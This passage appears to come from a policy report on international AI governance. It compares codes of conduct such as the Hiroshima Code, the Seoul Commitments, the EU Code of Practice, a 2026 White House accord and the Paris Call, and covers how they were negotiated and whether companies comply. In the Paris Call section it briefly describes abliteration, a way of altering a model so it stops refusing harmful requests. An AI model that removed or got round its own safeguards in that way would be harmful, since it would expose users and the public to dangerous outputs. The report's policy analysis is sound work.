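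The network could therefore admit more countries to its work on methods without giving them anyone's secrets. A member without a large laboratory can still contribute. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks, and the tools for them, for the agent exercise. Britain has also looked beyond the present members. In April 2026 technology secretary Liz Kendall named Germany alongside France and Canada as "middle powers" with which Britain would work on AI security, Reuters reported. Wider membership would not by itself close what Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) calls an "ever-widening AI capacity gap", because a shared test is of limited use to a country that has neither the staff to run it nor access to the best models.

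Members also have to decide how far to go beyond science. Opinio Juris describes the institutes as a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy, but the network's guidance stays on the scientific side, which makes agreement easier. The EU can fine developers while the United States relies on voluntary testing, yet both can accept the same method for grading a model's answers. However, a government may receive a comparable score and still not know whether it is high enough to justify delaying a release.

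Some governments now want the network to make results more useful to non-members. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments signed in November, recognises that the network could make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Canada, France, Japan and Britain were the only network members to sign as countries. To serve non-members, the network would need staff and money from its members.

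China's absence is harder to resolve. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China to secure global guardrails. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which Western institutes already test, so both sides would gain from agreeing on how to interpret the results. But Chatham House finds that the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models served partly to track a competitor. It is also unclear which Chinese body could take part, since the country's AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of research organisations.

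Joint work with China on translation, grading and public tests would reveal little, because the network already publishes its methods. The case for joint work is much weaker for hacking exercises or attacks on safeguards, where the details of a test could help an attacker. A limited technical exchange therefore looks more realistic than full membership, and it would not require the United States to share anything about its unreleased models.

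## What a code of conduct for AI developers is, and how far it binds

Codes of conduct call on developers to act on the risks that tests reveal, but they vary widely in how demanding they are. One recent example fits on a single page and specifies no penalty, while the EU Code of Practice sets deadlines in days and is backed by a law.

### Four features of a code

A code of conduct is addressed to developers and describes practices they could fail to follow. Codes differ in who wrote them, who accepts them, how specific their duties are and what happens after a breach.

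It matters who writes a code because companies that draft their own rules may leave out the expensive ones. When a company publicly accepts a code, critics can hold that company to its word. The code's duties must be specific for anyone to recognise a breach. The consequences of a breach range from embarrassment to, indirectly, a large fine.

These features separate a code from three similar kinds of document:

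- States accept a declaration, such as the one at Bletchley Park. A developer cannot break it, because the developer promised nothing.
- Experts in a standards body write a technical standard, usually in enough detail for an auditor to certify that a company meets it. Companies can obtain such certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI.
- A company writes its own safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and can change it without asking anyone.

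Codes of conduct are hard to separate from company policies in practice. The Seoul Commitments consist largely of a promise to write a safety policy and follow it, so each company decides much of what it has promised. If a company later relaxes its policy, its duties under the code also become weaker.

### The Hiroshima Code's eleven actions

The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima Code, but developers do not sign it, and it sets no penalty for breaking it. Since February 2025, developers have been able to show publicly how they apply the code by completing a questionnaire, the reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

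Its eleven actions fall into six groups:

| Group | What developers should do | What outsiders can check | What they usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (actions 1 and 2) | Find and reduce risks before and after release | How the released model behaves, and whether known flaws remain | What the company's own tests found |
| Openness (3, 4 and 5) | Publish a model's abilities and limits, share information on incidents, disclose risk policies | Whether the documents exist and what they contain | Whether the company left anything out |
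| Security (6) | Protect models from hackers, thieves and insiders | Very little until a breach becomes public | Most of the protections |
| Labelling (7) | Help people recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Whether a watermark is present and survives editing | Whether a better method was feasible |
| Research and purpose (8 and 9) | Give priority to safety research and to problems such as climate change and health | Published research and products | How much money and staff the work received |
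| Standards and data (10 and 11) | Support technical standards, protect personal data and intellectual property | Some participation in standards work | Most of the training data |

Labelling is the easiest action to check, because anyone can generate an image and look for the watermark. Security is probably the hardest, because a company can't fully describe its defences publicly without helping attackers. Outsiders therefore need confidential access to judge them.

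Even with access to a company, an evaluator could not check its compliance with every action in the G7 code. Developers should take "appropriate" measures against risk and "prioritise" safety research, but the G7 did not specify how much of either is required. An evaluator who had seen all of a company's accounts could report how much it spent on safety research, but could not establish whether that was enough to satisfy the code.

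### One duty in three codes

Sixteen companies made the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. The original sixteen came from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (2024). The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models and, if they had not yet set limits on acceptable risk, to set them before the next summit, in France.

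The EU Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, followed in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

All three codes include a duty to assess risks before release:

| | Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Seoul Commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 |
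|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release and throughout the system's life | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | A full assessment before release, with lighter tests at set points during development |
| Risks | A suggested list, including weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | Severe risks, which each company defines | Four compulsory subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation), plus others the company identifies |
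| Outside testers | A mixture of internal and independent testing | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified |
| Limit on risk | None | The company sets thresholds in advance | The company sets measurable levels of risk in advance and adds a safety margin |
| If the risk is too high | Reduce it | Do not develop or deploy the model | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
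| Who sees the result | The public, through reports on significant releases | The public, except for sensitive details | The EU AI Office, which receives a report on each model |

Suppose a new model breaks into a well-defended practice network. Under the Hiroshima Code, its developer should respond appropriately. Under the Seoul Commitments, the developer compares the result with a threshold it has already published, and critics can quote that threshold if the developer releases the model anyway. A developer that has signed the EU Code must also explain its reasoning to a regulator, normally by the day of release, though in some cases it can send the full report up to 15 business days later.

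The codes became more precise over time, but unevenly. The Hiroshima Code lists dangers in more detail than the later Seoul Commitments, which left the choice of dangers to the companies. Even under the EU Code, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, though the EU AI Office can challenge that decision. No code sets a common limit, such as a score on a hacking test above which nobody may release a model.

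The EU Code is much more exact than the G7's Hiroshima Code about what happens after release. Signatories to the EU Code must report serious incidents within fixed periods, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The G7 asked developers to work towards sharing such information but set no deadline.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

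About two dozen companies had signed the EU Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The other two chapters, on documentation and copyright, are meant for all providers of general-purpose models.

No company has to sign the EU's code of practice, and the Commission cannot fine one merely for breaking it. But the code spells out how to meet duties in the EU AI Act, which bind every provider within the Act's scope. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to show this another way and can expect more questions from the EU AI Office. The Commission can fine either one for breaking a duty in the Act. When it sets the amount, it can take a signatory's commitments into account.

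By not signing the EU Code, Meta avoided its specific procedures but not the legal duties in the AI Act. Companies that sign can still face enforcement, because following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Code is therefore a voluntary way to meet duties that the Act makes binding.

### The White House's Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a short text called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

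Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
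3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

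The text originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

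The agreement qualifies as a code because it has named signatories, and outsiders should be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But each company writes the standards its auditor will judge its controls against, and has an extra month to do it. A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak standards and an auditor who confirms that it follows them. The task force and companies also had not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls should monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

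LaCasse pointed out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. The government could still put pressure on a company that broke the agreement, much as it did over British testing in September. Trump could also do nothing, and the other signatories could not make him act.

### The Dumfries House Principles

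King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions between Europe and North America, then held confidential talks on a set of principles, which it published on 4 December. The ten principles include human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens, and AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design.

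It is unclear which companies have formally accepted the Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies with participants in the work, but lists no signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes several of the same companies as signatories. A company accused of a breach might argue that it helped draft the principles but never promised to follow them.

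Several of the principles are also impossible to break. One, that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", is an opinion about technology and doesn't require developers to do anything. The notes on putting the principles into practice are more useful. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about matters such as health or justice, and children need particular protection from manipulation, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). A company that sold a hospital a system for making such decisions, with no way to appeal to a human, would clearly be acting against that advice.

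There is no penalty for breaking the principles, and nobody checks compliance. The foundation did not intend to design a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions of values (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). The principles are closer to a declaration than to a code of conduct, although companies helped write them and a few of the practical notes could serve as duties.

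### Are voluntary codes worthless?

Critics of voluntary codes argue that a company will sign when the promise is a small burden and break it when keeping it becomes a large one. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR after the White House signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens.

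The criticism that companies promise what they already do has some merit. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with outside evaluators when they agreed to hire them, as AFP's *Tout savoir sur le code de bonne conduite* (2026) noted. The promise mainly makes it more awkward for these two companies to stop using outside evaluators.

A code that companies keep imperfectly can still matter, because others, most clearly legislators, can use it. In the Seoul Commitments, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. Legislators noted in the law's findings that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that their reporting was inconsistent. The law could therefore require something companies had shown they could do. A few developers had published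 frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments were not the only source of the practice.

Courts can use a code too, though less directly. In a negligence case, a judge or jury may consider what careful companies in the industry normally do, and a code that most of them have signed is some evidence of that. Under consumer law, the US Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could try the same argument against a developer that advertised a safety commitment and ignored it. It would be much easier to show that a developer lacked a promised auditor than that it failed to take "appropriate measures". The commission would also have to be willing to bring the case, and Duball observed that Trump left it out when he listed the bodies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

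So far, plaintiffs have relied mainly on existing law. A class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, alleges that the company violated California's law on computer access and fraud, a claim that doesn't depend on any code of conduct.

Customers such as banks and government departments have a more reliable method. They can write a code's duties into their contracts with developers and enforce those duties in court. This works only for customers with enough bargaining power, and a contract protects the customer better than it protects everyone else.

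A company's refusal to sign a code can also be informative. Meta rejected the EU Code in 2025 but signed the White House agreement the following year, which suggests that it objects less to making safety promises than to making detailed ones connected to a law. Refusal is weak evidence about how safe a company is, since a careful company may think a code is badly written. A missing signature is even weaker evidence when it is not publicly known whether the company was invited to sign, as with Microsoft and Amazon and the White House agreement.

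The more serious objection is that a voluntary code can delay a law, because a government that wants to avoid regulation can point to the companies' promises and argue that the problem is being dealt with. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the same agreement only "a start".

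It is hard to show that the agreement has delayed anything, because Trump already opposed new federal rules and Congress was already deadlocked. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves room for turning the four layers into law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judged the agreement a positive step in many ways because it offers a path towards self-regulation. People who want a binding law have reason to worry about that path, because legislators may be less inclined to act while self-regulation appears to be working.

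A code written by the largest companies may also favour them over smaller competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in mid-September that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks, modelled on the organisation through which the American securities industry regulates itself. Two competitors, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, accused the American companies of trying to write their own rules and protect their lead. Both have a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable, because an audit that costs OpenAI a trivial share of its revenue could be a serious burden for a small developer.

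The risk that a code will delay legislation depends largely on whether the code or the law comes first. The EU had already passed its AI Act when experts wrote the Code of Practice, so nobody could use the code as a reason not to pass a law. A company that abandons the EU Code must still meet the Act's requirements, whereas no federal law obliges a company that abandons the White House agreement to keep its auditor.

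## How international codes are negotiated and adopted

An international code usually starts when leaders ask their officials to write one. A small group produces a draft, often by adapting an existing text, and may invite outsiders to comment. Negotiators put square brackets around wording that some of them reject, then cut or soften it until nobody objects. Ministers or leaders adopt the result by consensus, so any of them can block it. Companies may then sign up, and the sponsors may create a way for them to report what they have done.

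Few codes go through every stage. The table compares the three main codes with the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed together in November 2026.

| | Hiroshima Code | EU Code of Practice | Seoul Commitments | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | G7 leaders | The EU AI Act | Britain and South Korea, as summit hosts | France, as host |
| Who wrote it | G7 officials | Independent experts | The hosts and the companies | Not public |
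| Drafts published for comment | One, of the accompanying principles | Three | None | None |
| How companies accept it | They can report on how they apply it | They sign | They agree to the text | They sign |

### From the Hiroshima summit to a code

The G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima process at their summit in May 2023, according to National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). They asked ministers to form a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. The leaders suggested subjects such as copyright, disinformation and transparency, but did not yet ask for a code of conduct.

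Over the summer the OECD surveyed the G7 governments to find out where they agreed. Disinformation, intellectual property and privacy were among their main worries. Ministers welcomed the resulting report on 7 September and announced that they would write principles and a code for organisations developing advanced AI. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists safety measures, transparency and risk management among the planned contents.

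The negotiators could build on a text that companies had already accepted. In July 2023 seven American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a list of dangers they would test for. The Hiroshima Code's list is very similar and even includes the possibility that a model might copy itself. Some of the language the companies had agreed to therefore probably entered the code before any public consultation.

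On 13 October the G7 published eleven draft principles as the basis for the more detailed code. The European Commission opened a survey on them the same day and closed it a week later, according to the law firm Covington (2023). Respondents rated the importance of each principle and could suggest new ones. According to another law firm, Wiggin, the Commission also asked which organisations the principles should cover and how to monitor compliance, and planned to use the answers in the G7 negotiations.

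The consulting firm EY (2023) submitted its answers on the last day. According to the survey form, the draft G7 principles would not affect the EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, wanted a twelfth principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI (Davies, *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*), but the G7 did not add one.

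The leaders adopted the principles and the code on 30 October, ten days after the survey closed. They called the principles a "living document", which left room for later changes. No public record shows which government asked for which wording, but comparing the surviving October draft with the adopted text shows what changed.

| Passage | Draft, 13 October 2023 | Final version, 30 October 2023 |
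|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI" | "the most advanced AI systems", among them generative AI and "the most advanced foundation models" |
| Heading of the last principle | Data input "controls and audits" | Data input "measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property" |

The first change narrowed the scope. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) covered foundation models in general, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. The final version, the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Advanced AI system* (2023), covered only "the most advanced" foundation models and did not define which those were. A company with a model some way behind the frontier could reasonably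 argue that the principles were not meant for it. The Commission's press release on the adoption, *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on guiding principles*, still described the scope in the draft's broader terms.

The second change is harder to classify. The new heading is weaker in one respect, because an outsider can confirm an audit, while almost anything can count as a "measure". But it also includes personal data and intellectual property, which had been among governments' main concerns in the OECD survey.

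In the same press release, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on developers to "sign and implement" the code as soon as possible. But the G7 had not created anything for them to sign, and had promised only to develop proposals for monitoring with the OECD and others.

### Wider support and the reporting framework

In December 2023 the G7 combined its work in the *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*. It has four parts: an analysis of risks and opportunities, the principles, the code, and joint projects on tools and good practice. The G7 also extended the principles beyond developers to everyone involved with AI and added a twelfth principle, on responsible use.

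Japan then looked for support outside the G7. In May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. Its members support the framework voluntarily. They had no vote on the original wording, so the G7 could widen the code's support without reopening the text. But governments may feel less responsible for a text they did not help write.

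The monitoring system took longer. Under Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, the OECD drafted a questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between July and September. Some wanted the OECD to remove duplicate questions and match the questionnaire to other voluntary reporting schemes. The OECD launched the final version in February 2025, 15 months after the leaders adopted the code.

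Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that contributed to the pilot and then promised to complete the questionnaire. Their involvement made it more likely that companies could answer the questions, but it also meant that the organisations under scrutiny helped design the questionnaire.

### The EU's public drafts

The EU AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage and assist the drafting of codes of practice. It also let the Commission impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A company that disliked the draft therefore could not count on avoiding common rules by delaying the talks.

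Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, including developers, smaller businesses, academics, campaigners and copyright holders. They worked in four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards.

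The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, found "promising advances" in how the first drafts dealt with risk management at frontier developers. The final code was due by 2 May but appeared on 10 July.

Because the drafts are public, outsiders can see which provisions the chairs weakened. The second draft required every developer of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In the third draft, this became a risk that developers should consider. The chairs could defend the change by arguing that discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, and that other parts of the Act cover uses such as recruitment. Civil society groups objected that companies would have much more freedom to ignore the risk.

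The final version also dropped a duty from the copyright chapter. The third draft had required developers to make reasonable efforts to find out about protected material in datasets they obtained from others. Groups representing authors, performers and publishers were dissatisfied with the result.

Other demanding provisions remained in the final text, including outside evaluation before release (with exceptions) and deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Companies had reason to resist both, because outside evaluation can delay a release and a quick report may expose a problem before the company understands it. The chairs could keep them because they did not need every company's approval to finish the text.

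Companies voiced their objections as they decided whether to sign the code. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the company refused because the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but objected to the copyright rules and thought that other parts would harm innovation. Google signed despite worrying that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. In early July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and other business leaders asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act. A week later, Mistral said it would sign the code.

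In April 2025 the Trump administration also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. It is difficult to tell how much the letter or any company's lobbying affected the final text, because the chairs were dealing with hundreds of conflicting comments.

### The Seoul Commitments

Britain and South Korea, which hosted the May 2024 summit, agreed the Seoul Commitments directly with the companies. They published no drafts and held no public consultation, so nobody outside the talks can say which promises the companies refused or softened.

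The ideas had developed in public, however. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued its own survey of good practice. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, one aim of the summits was to give companies a place to present their safety frameworks and improve them. Anthropic published a framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one in December, and Google DeepMind followed four days before the Seoul announcement.

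The hosts therefore asked the whole group to adopt a practice that its most advanced members had already started. This probably helps explain why companies as different as Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI joined. Each company could write its own framework and choose its own thresholds, so the negotiators did not have to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

Speed was another advantage. Britain and South Korea agreed on a text with 16 companies about six months after the Bletchley summit, whereas the EU took more than nine months from its opening meeting to the final code. But the Seoul text left much of the difficult work to the companies, each of which later wrote its own framework without needing an outside body's approval.

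### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron invited researchers, specialists and industry figures to a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, as Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported. The roughly 50 participants, some of whom joined by video, included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft. By the evening Macron had a signed declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

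The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories:

- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and Domyn.
- Civil society: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Bengio leads LawZero, a safety research organisation, and Ifri is a French institute for international relations.

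Britain was not on that list, although Burnham had joined the call and offered UK AISI's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). By the next morning the Dutch government had published a list that added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list has nine companies because it omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and it also omits the civil society groups. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or the Dutch list was incomplete.

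The signatories made three main commitments, though the details vary in strength. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone in the AI industry accountable according to their role, and to share information about incidents and early signs of danger.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public collection of tests and results | No deadline or named organiser |
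| Independent evaluators | Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders | Only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations the developer controls |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers acknowledge the danger | No specific action required |
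| Legal responsibility | Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | No promise to pass a law |
| Serious incidents | All recognise the value of stronger reporting and faster alerts | They will only explore whether a new way of cooperating would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation | The person needs reasonable grounds for concern |

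The shutdown promise is the most specific. An evaluator with access to a company could check whether the company has a way to stop a model during training and whether staff have tested it. The promise on independent evaluators is much weaker, because a company can keep it by continuing its existing arrangements.

The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise adds little in a country that has no such standards.

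The treatment of open-weight models looks like a compromise. The signatories named abliteration as a danger, but also stressed the benefits of open models for research and safety. Abliteration alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and anyone who has the model's weights can try it. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs all publish open models or help others to do so, and would have had reason to oppose a ban.

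In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the parties call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Dutch version also includes "verification", but the official Canadian version does not. It is unclear which wording came first. The difference matters because, without verification, a company could satisfy this part of the text by reporting on itself.

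The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Germany and Italy are also missing from both lists, so only four of the seven G7 countries had joined by 10 November. Google and Meta had signed the White House agreement less than six weeks earlier, so they did not object to safety promises in general.

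CeSIA, a French think tank that works on major AI risks, said the Paris Call lacked teeth. This is largely correct, because the signatories set no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the two leading AI powers.

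But a declaration has value beyond enforcement. A journalist can now ask OpenAI or Anthropic whether it can shut down a model that only its own staff are using, and the public collection of tests would be useful even if some countries ignored it. The declaration is also open to new signatories. Its value will depend on whether the organisers produce the common framework, which had no published timetable when they signed.

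### What consensus does to the wording

When every party can block a text, the party that will accept the least has the most influence on each clause. Suppose that two governments are negotiating and that we score the strictness of each clause from 0 to 10. Government A would accept testing rules up to 8 but incident reporting only up to 2. Government B would accept 3 on testing and 9 on reporting. If they settle each clause separately, the result is:

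$$\text{testing}=\min(8,3)=3 \qquad \text{reporting}=\min(2,9)=2$$

Each government was willing to accept a strict rule on one subject, but the final text is weak on both. Adding a third government can make the text weaker on either subject but cannot make it stricter.

Negotiators can do better by bargaining over several provisions together. A government that cares more about testing than reporting might accept stricter reporting in return for stricter testing. Such bargains take time, and the G7 had only ten days between the end of its survey and the adoption of its code. Negotiators in a hurry are more likely to add "as appropriate" to a clause and let each side interpret it differently.

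The declarations that governments signed at the AI summits show pressure towards vagueness, though they did not become steadily vaguer. Bletchley's had 29 signatories and Seoul's had 11, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The declaration from the February 2025 summit in France was very short and had the most signatories of the three. China signed it, but Britain and the United States, two of the most important governments, did not. Britain found it too vague on global governance and national security, and the United States disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and diversity.

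The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, brought official delegations from more than 80 countries. They organised their declaration around seven "chakras", or themes, such as wider access to AI resources. CeSIA gave its verdict in the title of its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

An agreement's subject also affects how many governments will sign it. Dozens of countries joined a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI the day after the Paris Call, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Protecting children is popular almost everywhere and does not require a government to discuss its position in the race for the most powerful models. France had not joined a 21 September appeal in which leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger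 human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The strictness of a code appears to depend more on who has to agree, and what happens if they refuse, than on how many people take part. Only six governments first signed the Paris Call, yet much of its wording is tentative. They wanted developers to sign the same text, so developers' objections counted as well as those of governments. The EU's process involved 27 member states and about 1,000 participants, but it produced the most detailed code.

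UK Prime Minister Burnham has proposed the Manchester Compact for the G20. It would cover openness about risks, independent checks, human intervention when AI goes wrong, and safeguards against misuse. The compact is still a proposal and does not yet bind any other government, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*. The G20 includes both the United States and China and normally works by consensus. Trump had already rejected Burnham's push for global rules in September, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). Burnham could seek a loose text that everyone accepts, or he could seek a stricter one for a smaller group and invite others to join later, as Japan did with the Friends Group.

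### How much influence companies should have

Critics of the EU process thought developers had too much access to the people writing the code. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers could attend special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. The Commission had a reason for the workshops, since these companies would have to apply the rules. But a company may exaggerate how hard a rule is to follow, and campaigners without access to its systems cannot easily prove it wrong.

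Large companies may also favour rules that hurt their rivals. In June 2026, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fear to promote regulation that would stop competitors catching up. Five months later Mistral and both American companies signed the Paris Call, which contains little that would be expensive for a smaller developer.

The case for involving companies is that they know things governments do not. A developer can explain when during training a test would be informative, or how long its engineers need to find the cause of an incident. Officials who write rules without this information may require a test that nobody can run, or set a deadline so short that companies can only guess at the cause. The Seoul Commitments relied on ideas that companies had already tried, and the OECD's pilot revealed problems in its questionnaire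 before the launch.

These arguments support asking companies for evidence, but they do not establish that companies should approve the final wording. In the EU, developers submitted comments and independent chairs decided what to write, whereas the Seoul Commitments contained only what the companies would accept. The EU's method is harder to use internationally because it worked alongside a law that would apply even to companies that refused to sign.

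Organisers can make company influence easier to judge by publishing each draft, the comments on it and the reasons for major changes. The EU published its drafts, so critics noticed when discrimination moved off the compulsory list. Nobody can check the Seoul Commitments in the same way. Negotiators may be less willing to suggest a compromise when their own supporters are watching, but organisers could keep the discussions private and still publish the drafts.

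Governments can also bring more expertise of their own than they could when the G7 adopted the Hiroshima Code, before any national AI safety institute had started work. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, UK AISI is due to set out standards for governments to discuss as part of Burnham's proposal. Its staff have tested models from most of the leading developers, so they can challenge a company that calls a test impossible, although they still rely on those developers for access.

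## Whether companies keep the commitments they sign

People use "compliance" to mean at least four things: signing a code, publishing the policy it calls for, doing what the policy says, and making AI less dangerous. A company can sign a code, publish a policy and follow it exactly, and still release a dangerous model if the policy allows too much risk.

| Meaning of compliance | How researchers measure it | What they can miss |
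|---|---|---|
| Signing | Lists of signatories | Everything the company does afterwards |
| Publishing a policy | Lists of published policies, and scores for their wording | Whether staff follow the policy |
| Doing what the policy says | Companies' own reports, searches for public evidence, evaluators inside the company | Practices the company keeps private |
| Reducing risk | Tests of models and their safeguards | Whether the code caused the improvement |

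Most research concerns published documents because anyone can read them. Direct evidence on risk is rare, though UK AISI's jailbreak tests come close.

### What organisations told the OECD

The OECD publishes organisations' full answers to its questionnaire on the Hiroshima Code but does not check them, and taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code. It published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 in the first eleven months of 2026.

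| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
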